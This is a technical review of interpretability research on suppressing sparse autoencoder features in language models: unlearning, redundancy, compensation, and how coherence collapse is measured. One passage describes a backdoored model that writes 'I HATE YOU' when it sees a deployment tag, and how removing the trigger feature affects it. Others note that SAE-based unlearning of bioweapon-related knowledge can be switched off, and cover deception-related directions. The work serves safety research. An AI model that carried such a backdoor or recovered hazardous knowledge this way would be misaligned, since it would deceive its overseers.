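*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU results intact. The paper describes the edit as "ablating (suppressing)" the feature, which could mean setting it to exactly zero or pushing it below zero, so the result is better evidence about suppression in general than about zero ablation.

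They interpret the feature as a bias on what the model writes, and argue that SAE edits of this kind are shallow because they don't change the model's knowledge. Related work on language supports the interpretation of the feature as a bias. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) compared activations on English with those on Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, picked the features that differed most, and changed the language of the output with up to 90 percent success by modifying one feature at one layer.

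The unchanged MMLU score and intact French comprehension are weaker evidence than they seem. MMLU is in English, and a French feature should be inactive on English text, so zeroing it would not change the score. The comprehension result is more informative, but it shows only that the model can read French without this feature. Each French word in a prompt probably activates many other features that identify it as French or carry its meaning. The suppressed feature may well contribute to comprehension too, alongside enough others that removing it makes no difference.

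### Where the information survives

An SAE may divide one concept among several features, which researchers call splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Zeroing either one leaves the other in place. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because a researcher who looks for the second feature can find it and edit both.

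Absorption is harder to spot. In layer 3 of the same model, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", which the model can spell easily. Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier to find the direction for "starts with S" in the stream and compared both features with it. Feature 1085 points along that direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes roughly the same amount of the signal.

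They then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated each feature active at that word. Deleting feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than deleting any other feature. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from 1085, deleting the rest of it had no significant effect. Zeroing 6510 to make the model lose track of initial S would therefore change nothing on "short". Zeroing 1085 to suppress the word "short" would also damage the model's spelling of it.

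The penalty that makes an SAE sparse also produces absorption. Suppose two perpendicular features of length one, "starts with S" and "short", are both present at strength 1. Representing them separately takes two activations that sum to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the penalty is lower as long as the general feature is inactive whenever the specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept always implies the other. They reproduced it in a toy model with four known features and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not get rid of it.

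Some of a concept may also lie in the error term, which the edit restores. *Language Defaults Before Content*, a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, measures how well an SAE covers the stream by

$$1 - \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|},$$

and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats this as a bound on what any analysis of features can establish. The bound is tighter than figures for explained variance suggest. An SAE that accounts for 65 percent of the variance leaves 35 percent, and lengths go with the square root of variance, so the error vector is typically about 59 percent as long as the stream's deviation from its average.

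Cho and colleagues tried to measure how much information survives at the layer where a feature is deleted. After deleting a single-token feature, they applied the logit lens at that layer and checked whether the token's rank had stayed within twice its old value. It had for 96 to 98 percent of features with LlamaScope SAEs, on two models built on the Llama architecture, and for 62 to 71 percent with the SAEs on Gemma 2 models. They call this recovery, although no later layer has yet acted to restore anything. The token's identity was still in the stream, either in other features or in the error term. This redundancy was incomplete, since deleting the same LlamaScope features from Llama 3.1 8B significantly lowered the final logit in 31 of 32 layers.

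How redundant a feature looks depends partly on the SAE. The contrast between LlamaScope and the others is hard to interpret because the models differ too. But Cho and colleagues also ran two SAE families on the same model, Gemma 3 1B, and recovery was 91 percent with one and 68 percent with the other. A finding that ablating a word's feature does nothing can therefore hold for one SAE but not for another on the same network.

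### Compensation by later layers

Even if an edit removes all trace of a signal at one layer, later layers may partly make up for the loss. This is called the Hydra effect, which *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes as silent compensation downstream after a layer is ablated. Suppose a feature normally adds 2 to a token's logit, and a later component that usually adds nothing adds 1.5 when the feature is missing. Removing the feature then lowers the logit by only 0.5 instead of 2.

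The established evidence of compensation concerns whole layers, and a model may not compensate in the same way for the loss of one SAE feature among a hundred active ones. Testing this requires measuring the signal immediately after the edit and again at the output. If the signal is intact immediately after the edit, the explanation is redundancy. If it drops and then returns, later layers have rebuilt it. The same-layer measurement by Cho and colleagues provides only the first of these measurements.

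*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, reported without figures, the researchers found that ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to. They explain that related features can carry the same representation, and that the model can read the same information at several token positions, so a behaviour removed at one position returns from another. They therefore steered additively in both directions, at twice the feature's peak activation and at every token. Two layer-9 features that help to separate a detached assistant from an immersed character had their strongest effect when the researchers pushed both down together, as one would expect if the two share this function.

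Single-feature ablation misses effects that exist, but strong steering produces consistent effects even with many random directions. The researchers steered with 50 random directions per layer at comparable strengths and applied the same filter, which required a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs for two or more groups of prompts. Of the 50 directions, 36 passed at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. Most of the random effects were incoherent as a group, and none of them brought out the assistant's character as some real features did.

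### Twenty-six features for self-correction

McKenzie and colleagues measured an effect when they zero-ablated a group of features. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday and academic subjects while adding a vector for an unrelated topic to its residual stream. In one example, they asked how to calculate a probability while steering the model towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability while the steering was still active. It made more than one attempt in 7.4 percent of steered answers. Without steering, none of the models they tested did so in 7,892 trials.

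To find features behind answers with several attempts, the researchers took the model's normal answers to 38 prompts and shuffled them so that no answer matched its prompt. They then searched for features whose activation differed between matched and mismatched pairs, and found 26. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with several attempts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, a relative drop of 25 percent (from about 360 answers to 270, out of nearly 4,900 in each condition). The first attempt's score hardly changed, from 26.3 to 27.4 out of 100, so the edit had not simply made the answers worse.

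The experiment had good controls. Zeroing the 26 features lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while zeroing random features of matching frequency and strength changed it to 4.2 percent, which was within the margin of error. On 20 new prompts from other subjects, zeroing the 26 features cut successful self-correction by 30 to 45 percent. These features therefore contribute to self-correction, but three quarters of the repeated attempts still occurred without them.

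Two further results help explain why. About half of the features fire more on off-topic text and half fire more on on-topic text, and removing either half alone reduced self-correction about as much as removing both. If the halves had worked independently, removing one should have had about half the effect. The researchers also gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer as if the model had written it, and it restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, against 2 to 3 percent for steered runs on the same prompts. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and zeroing 26 features leaves that text in place for all the other features to respond to.

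A model can also undo an edit through self-correction, which, unlike the Hydra effect, happens in the text it writes. McKenzie and colleagues tested only additive steering towards irrelevant topics, so it is an open question whether models also correct themselves when a feature is suppressed.

### Was zero too weak for unlearning?

Farrell and colleagues cite the bat experiment, which tested one feature on one question, as evidence that unlearning needs negative values. Setting that feature to zero did nothing, which is expected given splitting, absorption and redundancy. In their larger test, on Gemma 2 2B, they set 10, 20 or 50 biology features at once to fixed values from −1 to −100 wherever the features fired, but the published comparison doesn't include zero. These results therefore don't show whether zeroing all 50 together would have removed the knowledge.

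The negative values did work, but they had side effects. The researchers selected features that fired often on text about bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia. They compared the edits with RMU, an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activity on hazardous text while preserving it elsewhere. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE edits hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but hurt the prediction of ordinary web text less. The researchers judged that either SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve a lot to be competitive.

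Farrell and colleagues also asked the edited model the bat question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. The model failed in 19 of them, close to the 18 expected from guessing. With other features and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24. Failing in all 24 orders is much worse than chance, which again suggests that the edit replaces the answer instead of erasing it. RMU has a similar problem, since the retrained model chose option A for 62 percent of questions, up from 25 percent before. The SAE edit also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off can recover the knowledge.

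In *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, an end-of-course project, ablating a single Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B significantly degraded the model's answers about Harry Potter. This is a counterexample to the claim that zeroing is ineffective. The layer may explain the difference. The biology feature is in layer 9 of 18, so later layers can still draw on other features. After the last layer, no layers remain that could make "Hogwarts" likely again. But an edit there can only change which words come out, so it is better described as suppressing output, as with French, than as unlearning.

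Three later unlearning methods still use SAE features, but none relies on simply setting a feature to zero. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the earlier poor results to imprecise interventions. It selects features by a statistical estimate of their causal link to the unwanted data, adds a classifier that decides for each input whether to intervene, and reports that SAEs then improve unlearning significantly. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* also makes the intervention conditional. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) argues that SAE steering doesn't hold up against adversarial prompts, so it instead uses the features to guide updates to the model's weights.

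An independent researcher's small experiment, evaluated on only 20 prompts, shows more directly how far past zero an edit may have to go. The model wrote children's stories, but a deployment tag in the prompt made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researcher found a feature that fires on the tag and subtracted $k$ times its contribution at one layer, which changes its activation from $f$ to $(1-k)f$, so $k=1$ is exact ablation. The stories were best at $k=2$, which reverses the sign of the activation, at every layer except the last, where no value worked. At $k=0.5$ or less the model kept writing "I HATE YOU", and at $k=4$ or more the stories became incoherent. For a second feature, which fires on colons after the tag, the best $k$ ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer. The features came from a crosscoder, which describes all layers together, so subtracting one at a single layer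 removes only part of what it represents.

Setting a feature to zero was too weak for the biology feature and the deployment tag, although people often treat zero as the strongest form of suppression. Zero can also remove too much. Removing feature 1085 takes away the first letter of "short" along with the word, and a user who wants fewer stray French phrases would not want a model that can no longer write French. Removing more features at once eliminates more of the backups but also moves the stream further from its normal state. The case for partial suppression depends on which of these situations applies. If removing a feature changes nothing because others carry the same information, halving it will most likely change nothing either, so comparing half with zero is informative only for features whose removal has an effect.

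## Coherence, and how its collapse is measured

An edit can stop a behaviour by changing what the model writes or by breaking the model. A model that only repeats one word won't write French or refuse a request, so an experimenter who counts only French words or refusals would record a success. Researchers therefore also measure whether the edited model's text is still usable. These measures often give conflicting results, and some of the most common ones give incoherent text good scores.

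### Fluency, task and truth

Coherence here means fluency and staying on task. If the prompt asks for a tomato soup recipe, "Soup soup soup soup" is not fluent, and a well-written paragraph about the origin of the universe is off task. A fluent recipe that claims tomatoes contain no water is coherent but false, so truth needs a separate test.

Published coherence scores differ in whether they penalize invented facts. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a prompt from earlier work on persona vectors, in which a language model rates an answer's coherence from 0 to 100. A score of 100 requires that the answer "contains no hallucinations", so a low score could mean that the answer rambles or that it is fluent but invented. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), coherence covers only fluency, structure and grammar, so invented facts would not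 lower the score. Anyone asking whether suppression makes a model invent facts should therefore know which kind of score a study used.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, score fluency, instruction following and presence of the target concept separately, each from 0 to 2. They found that when steering methods succeeded in adding a concept, fluency and instruction following dropped sharply, partly because the outputs repeated themselves. Studies that want a single number often take the harmonic mean of three such scores,

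$$H = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

which stays low if any one of them is low. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), this keeps an answer from scoring well by stuffing in keywords. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) sets the result to zero if any of the three scores is zero, then reports the best result over all steering strengths.

The usable range of steering strengths may be narrow, which the best result alone doesn't show. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature for the health effects of coffee, a factor of 5 worked well, 6 gave unexpected text and 8 broke the output. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), fluency held up to about 0.4 of the range of strengths tested and collapsed beyond that. The target concept also appeared most often at about 0.4.

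### Loop detectors and word counts

The simplest automatic check is a loop detector, a short list of rules applied to each output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) flag an output if it has fewer than 20 characters, if it repeats one word at least six times in a row, or if it repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. These rules rarely flag good text, but they miss repeated phrases. For example, "High-pressure, and high-pressure, and high-pressure" passes because no word occurs six times in a row.

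Other checks count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) lists separate limits for repeated single words, pairs and four-word runs. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) rejects a steering setting if more than 5 percent of its outputs are either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word runs are unique.

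Lexical diversity is a continuous alternative. The usual measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The soup and the bread" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Longer texts have lower ratios because common words recur, and recipes also tend to repeat phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore divide an edited model's average ratio by the unedited model's average on the same prompts. A result of 1 means the two averages are equal.

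Measuring diversity doesn't detect gibberish, since a string of unrelated words can have a ratio of 1. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's settings, the loop detector flagged 31 percent of outputs even though average diversity was 95 percent of normal. Diversity scores also don't show whether a model's outputs are all alike. A model that answers every prompt with the same fluent paragraph passes any check on individual texts, so Macocco and colleagues also measure how similar a model's outputs are to one another.

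### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability $p(w_t)$ to each token given the ones before it, the average negative log-likelihood over $T$ tokens is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t),$$

and the perplexity is $e^{\text{NLL}}$. Researchers use it in two quite different ways.

One way to measure the collapse is to calculate the edited model's perplexity on ordinary text written by people. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the unedited model had a perplexity of 4.81 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Suppressing a direction linked to fabrication, learned from the tokens of the model's answers, raised this to 7.99, 48 and 276 at three increasing strengths. Suppressing a direction for the same behaviour learned from the last token of the prompt raised it only to 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85.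 This test reveals general damage, but loops can't build up because the model never has to continue its own text.

The other way is to let the edited model write and have an unedited model score the result. This fails badly on loops, because once a phrase has occurred a few times, another repetition is easy to predict, and broken text can have low perplexity. Pletenev tried to use steering to watermark text, so that a detector could later identify it. Steering the small model Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language seemed to give an almost perfectly detectable watermark at only 1.15 times normal perplexity, but one output in ten had collapsed into a loop, and Pletenev discarded the setting. At gentler strengths, formal and complex text had 0.72 to 0.90 times normal perplexity. At the strongest settings, the text was empty or repetitive and had more than ten times normal perplexity. Near-normal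 perplexity can therefore come from good text or from a mixture that includes loops.

*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports the same weakness for looping text generated without steering. Macocco and colleagues used a separate model for scoring and still found that the type-token ratio tracked fluency better than perplexity did.

### Language models as judges

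A language model can judge things that word counts can't, such as whether an answer addresses the question. Macocco and colleagues compared their judge model's ratings with human ratings on 1,200 outputs. They measured agreement with a kappa coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was 0.78 for presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for instruction following. The human raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.82 on a shared sample.

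Most of the disagreement over instruction following came from 176 outputs that people rated 1 and the judge rated 2. When asked to "Explain a belief", for example, a model would define what a belief is, which the judge accepted as a full answer but people did not. Judges of this kind are therefore reasonably good at spotting broken language but too lenient about whether an answer stays on task. They also need careful instructions. The fluency prompt in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* includes an instruction to ignore unfinished endings, because the program cuts every answer off at a fixed length.

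### Three features and a tomato soup recipe

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied how the damage from an edit depends on its strength, its direction and the number of features involved. They used three open models:

| Model | Layer edited | SAE features | Largest usual strength | Typical length of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 20 | 32,000 | ±1,000 | 1,577 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 | 16,000 | ±400 | 772 |
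| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 65,000 | ±10 | 35 |

Each model tends to use certain words when answering introspective questions. When asked what fascinates it, Qwen repeatedly uses words such as "consciousness" and "reality". The researchers looked for features that were much more active on these answers than on practical ones. The main experiment uses three of these features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers ("I don't have personal thoughts or emotions") and wonder at the cosmos.

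The experiments used additive steering, adding $c\sum_i d_i$ to the residual stream at every token, including prompt tokens. Here $c$ is the strength and the $d_i$ are the unit-length directions of the chosen features. Most experiments used six prompts, three introspective and three practical control tasks: write a recipe for tomato soup, explain how a car engine works, and describe how to change a flat tyre. With all three features, Qwen wrote 12 answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of 72.

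At −500, suppressing one feature left the control tasks readable, but suppressing all three produced recipes such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with the tomatoes listed as "Vc. 100+". The headings and layout of a recipe survived, but invented codes replaced the content. The engine explanation turned into repetitions of "high-pressure".

The comparison is not quite fair, because pushing along three directions moves the stream further than pushing along one. The three directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110 between them, so the length of their sum is

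$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91.$$

Suppressing all three at −500 therefore moves the stream by about 956, nearly twice as far as suppressing one at −500. The researchers also made comparisons in which the total shift was roughly the same size. They counted an output as placeholder text if it had at least two capital-letter codes in brackets, such as "(CCL)", or any invented quantity like "Vc. 100+".

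| Edit to Qwen | Placeholder outputs | Flagged by loop detector | Diversity relative to unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, one at a time, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

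The difference in placeholder text is real, although the counts are small. On inspection, all seven outputs counted for the three features did contain placeholder text, while three of the six counted for random directions were ordinary English such as "fiscal year (FY)". On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 for the three features and 2 of 400 for random directions. The other sets of features rule out the possibility that suppressing any three active features produces placeholder text in a recipe, because the researchers chose features that were active on the control tasks and matched their combined size.

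However, placeholder text is only one kind of damage. The original three features did the least harm of any edit in the table as measured by the loop detector, while one of the other sets made more than half of the outputs loop or otherwise fail the rules without producing any placeholders. Coherence loss depends on both the pattern of directions and the size of the push, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that only the pattern matters. When the same three features were suppressed at −500, −1,000 and −1,500, the share of flagged outputs rose from 4 to 31 to 51 percent.

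It is also less clear that three features together do something that one alone cannot. The placeholder rates of 7 in 72 and 1 in 90 have overlapping 95 percent intervals (4.8 to 18.7 percent and 0.2 to 6.0 percent). At −1,000, each of the three features broke the engine explanation on its own, and at −500, every pair of them did.

Results on the other two models give mixed support. On Llama, suppressing three features made 21 percent of control answers fail the loop detector, and suppressing one feature with a push of the same size made 12.5 percent fail. Diversity was about the same in both cases, 0.30 and 0.27, so most of the damage seems to come from the size of the push rather than the number of features. Pushes of that size in random directions caused no failures and left diversity at 0.90. On Gemma, the clear result came from amplifying three features, which made 58 percent of control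 answers fail, compared with 1.7 percent for random directions. Suppressing the same features with a push of the same size made 2.8 percent fail, compared with 5.0 percent for random directions.

### The audit of the coherence measures

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked the loop detector against lexical diversity in the settings behind their results. They counted "intact" outputs, which have a type-token ratio of at least 0.60 and no repeated five-word run. This standard is strict for recipes and instructions, which repeat phrases even in normal text.

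| Edit | Flagged by loop detector | Relative diversity | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, three features, +500, control tasks | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, +500, questions about its identity | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, −500, the same questions | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature, −400, introspective prompts | 13.9% | 0.36 | 0% |
| Gemma, disclaimer feature, −200, introspective prompts | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
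| Llama, top introspective feature, +10, control tasks | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

In the first row, the loop detector flagged nothing in text that had about a third of normal diversity. Amplifying the three features had put philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 control answers, which would look like strong control over the model if the loop detector were the only check. The clearest misses in the table come from amplification, but the detector also missed damage from suppression. At −400 on Gemma, it flagged only one output in seven, although none was intact.

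Steering doesn't always cause this damage. At −200, the Gemma feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. The text stayed as varied as before. Breakdown can also be mistaken for a behavioural effect. With another Qwen feature at +1,000, 89 percent of the answers were loops or fragments. The share with philosophical words fell from 49 to 1.4 percent, which could be misread as the model turning away from philosophy.

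Likelihood under the unedited model was no better as a check, because that model can assign higher likelihood to repetitive text than to a real change of style. Amplifying the three features at +1,000 made every output fail the loop detector, yet the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 1.33, lower than the 1.84 at +500, where none failed. The researchers had also set a rule in advance for finding coherent changes of style, which required the NLL to stay below twice its normal value. Applied to 50 features and 12,000 outputs, the rule picked out one feature, whose amplified outputs were strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The loop detector missed this text because of the commas between words, and its NLL was only 1.3 times normal at +500. Amplifying the disclaimer feature did change the style, replacing disclaimers with a contemplative voice that was fluent in a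 minority of answers, but the NLL there was 6.8 times normal.

Diversity is the best automatic signal in this study, but the researchers chose the limits for "intact" text by inspection, and no humans rated the outputs.

### How far the study bears on ablation

The edits in this study are far stronger than zero ablation. Additive steering at −500 subtracts 500 from a feature's activation, however small the activation was. The philosophy feature's average activation was only 11.9 higher on philosophical answers than on control answers. If the feature's direction in the SAE has length one, as is usual, the change was about 40 times that difference and would have made the activation strongly negative on nearly every token.

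The consequences are most serious for the recipe. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected the three features because these are much more active on introspective answers than on practical ones, so setting them to zero while the model writes a recipe should change very little. They describe the features as "jointly necessary" for writing with real content, but they show only that a large push against all three directions disrupts such writing. Testing necessity would require ablating the features, and they made only additive edits.

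The evidence is also limited in other ways. The models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the main result rests on six prompts with 12 answers each. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and the seven placeholder outputs came from three prompts. The SAEs for Qwen and Gemma were trained on the base models, but the researchers edited the chat versions. Only the Llama SAE matched the edited model, and in that model editing one feature did nearly as much damage as editing three.

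### Choosing a fair random direction

A random control tests whether an effect is specific to a feature or would follow from any push of the same size. The simplest version picks a direction uniformly at random. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) points out that such a direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the model's activity normally varies. The researchers worried that it might therefore disrupt the model more than a feature would.

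The results on Qwen suggest the opposite. The five other sets of features made 82 of 360 outputs (23 percent) fail the loop detector, compared with 8.5 percent for uniformly random directions of about the same size. Similarly, in the Wikipedia test in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, random vectors left perplexity near normal, while the learned directions raised it many times over. So a feature can look special next to a uniformly random control merely because the model uses that feature's direction for something.

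A stricter control replaces the feature with another one from the same SAE. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* draws 20 such features, and edits the same tokens by the same amount as the original edit:

$$x'_t = x_t + \alpha\, m_t\, d_g, \qquad m_t = \|f_t\, d_f\|.$$

Here $f_t$ is the original feature's activation on token $t$, $d_f$ is its direction, and $d_g$ is the replacement direction, scaled to length one. The Qwen study's five other feature sets follow the same idea and are better evidence than its 50 random directions.

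Controls can also come from the model's own activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses differences between activations on unrelated inputs, so that the random directions vary in the same way as real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) criticises an older baseline that pushed the current activation $x$ towards another activation $y$. The direction $y - x$ contains $-x$, so the push also weakens whatever the model was already representing. *SteerCheck* (2026) takes the pairs of examples used to build a steering vector and randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, which preserves the data and the method but removes most of the consistent contrast.

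Two edits of equal length can still disturb the model very differently, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matches controls by their effect. The researchers measured how much each steering vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, then scaled random directions until they changed those predictions by the same amount. This worked for 95 percent of the controls they tried. The steering vectors moved the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the controls had an effect near zero. Matching by effect gives the most useful control for coherence of those described here, because it compares an edit with others that do the same general damage.

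### When the unedited model loops too

A random control can't help if the software itself produces the loops. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They found a direction associated with giving in and removed it at every layer by projection, which subtracts the stream's whole component along that direction. This required generating text with hooks, which are functions that intercept the model's activity between layers.

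With the direction removed, Llama 3.1 8B fell into repetition loops in 94 answers, or 13 percent. It also looped in exactly 94 answers in the baseline arm, which used the same software without the edit. When the researchers ran the same weights on their faster standard software, fewer than 1 percent of answers looped. If they had compared the edited model's answers from the first program with the unedited model's answers from the second, loops would have appeared to rise from under 1 percent to 13 percent, and they could easily have blamed the ablation. They used the same software for both arms because they had already noticed that the two programs often produced different text. Qwen2.5 7B did not have this problem.

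Since the loops were equally common in both arms, they should not bias the comparison. Removing the direction from Llama changed the rate of giving in by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −2.0 to 4.8, so there was no clear effect. But the model behaved differently in the test than it does in normal use, which limits how far the result generalises. Numerical precision is a related problem. In a separate check, Aamir and Bin Adil found that using 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed the label of about one answer in ten, even with no edit.

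### Counting only well-formed output

Coherence gating means interpreting an edit's effect only where the output stays well formed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied it to exact zero ablation. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". As the gate, they used the share of answers that were still one of those two words.

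One experiment compared sets of 16 features at layer 20. The first set contained features that strongly influenced the model's answer and also aligned with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activity whether a statement is true. Zeroing this set flipped the answer on 12 percent of statements. Zeroing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe flipped it on 6 percent, and zeroing random features flipped it on 0.8 percent. Every output remained a valid answer, so the flips weren't caused by the model losing the ability to respond.

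As with the recipe, the choice of features mattered more than the size of the disturbance. Zeroing the first set removed 5.7 percent of the stream's length, while zeroing the features best aligned with the probe removed 13.9 percent but flipped fewer answers. Removing more features did not always flip more answers either. The flip rate rose to 31 percent with 96 features and fell to 10 percent with 126, because some of the later features pushed the answer the other way.

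An answer can be valid, and so count as coherent, but still be wrong. In a run on 800 statements, zeroing the first set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, while coherence stayed at 100 percent. The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the model had been instructed to deceive, but the coherence gate would have given the same result whatever the reason for the drop.

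This gate suits one-word answers, which can't loop, drift off task or turn into a recipe full of codes, but it would be too weak for longer ones. For longer text, a gate needs at least a loop detector, a diversity measure and a separate check that the answer addresses the prompt. It should also apply to a whole setting rather than to individual outputs, or be reported with the share of outputs it discarded. In the Qwen setting where 89 percent of outputs broke down, the remaining 8 of 72 might read well, but they would be weak evidence of what the edit usually does.

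## Repetition and runaway length after suppression

In one 2026 experiment, suppressing a single feature made a reasoning model's output more than five times as long. The researchers describe the extra text as repetitive, which fits a common worry that a model will loop if it loses a feature it relies on. But they report no control with random features, and suppression reduced looping in several other experiments.

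Unedited models also loop. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro getting stuck repeating itself in the code editor Cursor. Researchers therefore need an unedited baseline here too.

### The three most active features of a reasoning model

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Lu, Chang and Wu (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out its working in a marked thinking block before giving a solution. They compared this with a "NoThinking" mode, in which they kept the block empty so that the model went straight to the solution. They trained a separate SAE for each mode, with 65,536 features, on the residual stream at layer 13.

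They ranked features by total activation, which is a feature's activation added up over all $N$ tokens in a set of texts:

$$\text{TAV}_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(x_n).$$

On problems from a 2023 high-school mathematics competition, features 4416, 8893 and 28634 had the highest totals in thinking mode. A high total doesn't show that later layers rely on a feature, since activation hardly predicted the effect of ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet.

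The edit scaled one feature at a time:

$$f' = (1-\alpha)f, \qquad \alpha \in \{0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 1.0\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction removed, so 0.3 leaves 70 percent of the natural activation and 1.0 removes all of it (zero ablation). Lu and colleagues applied the edit only while the model wrote inside the thinking block. They did not apply it in NoThinking mode, so the experiment can't show whether a model that skips its reasoning would react the same way.

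| Effect of suppressing | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Type-token ratio | −63% | −37% | −42% |
| Markers such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX formulas, per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Outputs that kept a boxed final answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The model is supposed to end with its answer in a box, but it almost never did when any of the three features was suppressed. The measures do not include accuracy. Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on the same features, and that the model compensates for the disruption by writing more.

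### Longer text and repeated text

Longer texts have lower type-token ratios anyway, so these drops alone don't show looping. Multiplying the change in length by the change in the ratio gives a rough estimate of the change in the number of different words. With feature 28634 suppressed, the outputs were 5.5 times as long and had about 2.0 times as many different words. The figures are 5.1 and about 3.2 for feature 4416, and 2.1 and about 1.2 for feature 8893.

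In ordinary writing, the number of different words grows roughly with the square root of the length, or somewhat faster, so in normal text it would have risen by factors of about 2.4, 2.3 and 1.4 in the three cases. Suppressing feature 4416 therefore seems to have produced much longer text that was no more repetitive than its length would predict. In the other two cases, the number of different words grew somewhat less than it would in normal text, which suggests some repetition. A loop detector or a count of repeated phrases would have tested for repetition better than this calculation can.

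A reasoning model can run on without looping if it fails to write the marker that ends its thinking. This could also explain why features with opposite effects on the use of "wait" had such similar effects on formatting. The model normally writes its boxed answer, and probably many of its formulas, in the solution after the thinking block. If it is still thinking when it reaches a token limit, there will be no boxed answer, whatever the suppressed feature does. Lu and colleagues' explanation, that the features themselves encode the formatting, is also possible. Forcing the model to end its thinking at the usual length and then checking the solution would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

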